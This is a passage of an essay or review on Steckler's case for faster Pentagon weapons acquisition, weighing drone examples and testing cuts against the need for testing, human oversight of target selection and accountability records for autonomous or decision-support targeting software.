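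There is still a good case for speed. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong with a new system, "we simply stop using it". In Iraq and Afghanistan, hundreds of soldiers and marines died because mine-resistant vehicles arrived years after troops had urgently asked for them.

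But adopting weapons too quickly can also do harm. The Pentagon rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, and marines received a weapon that was prone to fail. More recently, the Switchblade drone had limited early testing and was not ready for the heavy jamming in Ukraine.

Steckler concludes that testing and oversight should be "modernized, not eliminated". But in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to its testing office's staff and 80 percent to the office's budget. He wants the Pentagon to hire specialists who would attack its own systems as an enemy would, for example by poisoning training data or fooling sensors. He also proposes more simulated and real test ranges, and an anonymous channel for troops to report failing equipment. That channel would address the fear of bad news that Hicks described.

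Steckler's view that cheap drones can be tested largely in the field makes sense when a person is steering. If the drone fails, the unit loses the drone and perhaps the mission. A cheap drone that picks its own targets could kill a civilian or a friendly soldier, and its low price doesn't limit that harm. Steckler partly accepts this, since he says the Ukrainian approach suits systems that people operate. It would be better to set the amount of testing by what the system is allowed to decide. The Pentagon could then buy a drone like LUCAS quickly, but hold back new target-selection software for it until testers had checked the software.

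Oversight is the hardest bottleneck to judge because some of the delay is intentional. Pilots recall waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Better software could shorten the wait by gathering information faster, but it could also tempt commanders to skip checking who else is in the building. Steckler would accept full autonomy for intercepting a missile aimed at a city, but would keep people in charge of weighing harm to civilians. He admits that the line between such cases is blurry, so he emphasizes clear, enforceable accountability most.

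That has to start early in the acquisition process. If nobody requires a targeting program to record what it recommended and who approved it, investigators may not be able to reconstruct the decision after a bad strike. The senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 could demand such a record for an autonomous weapon. Decision-support software appears to fall outside the directive, and it's unclear which office would insist on a record for it now that the old requirements process is gone.
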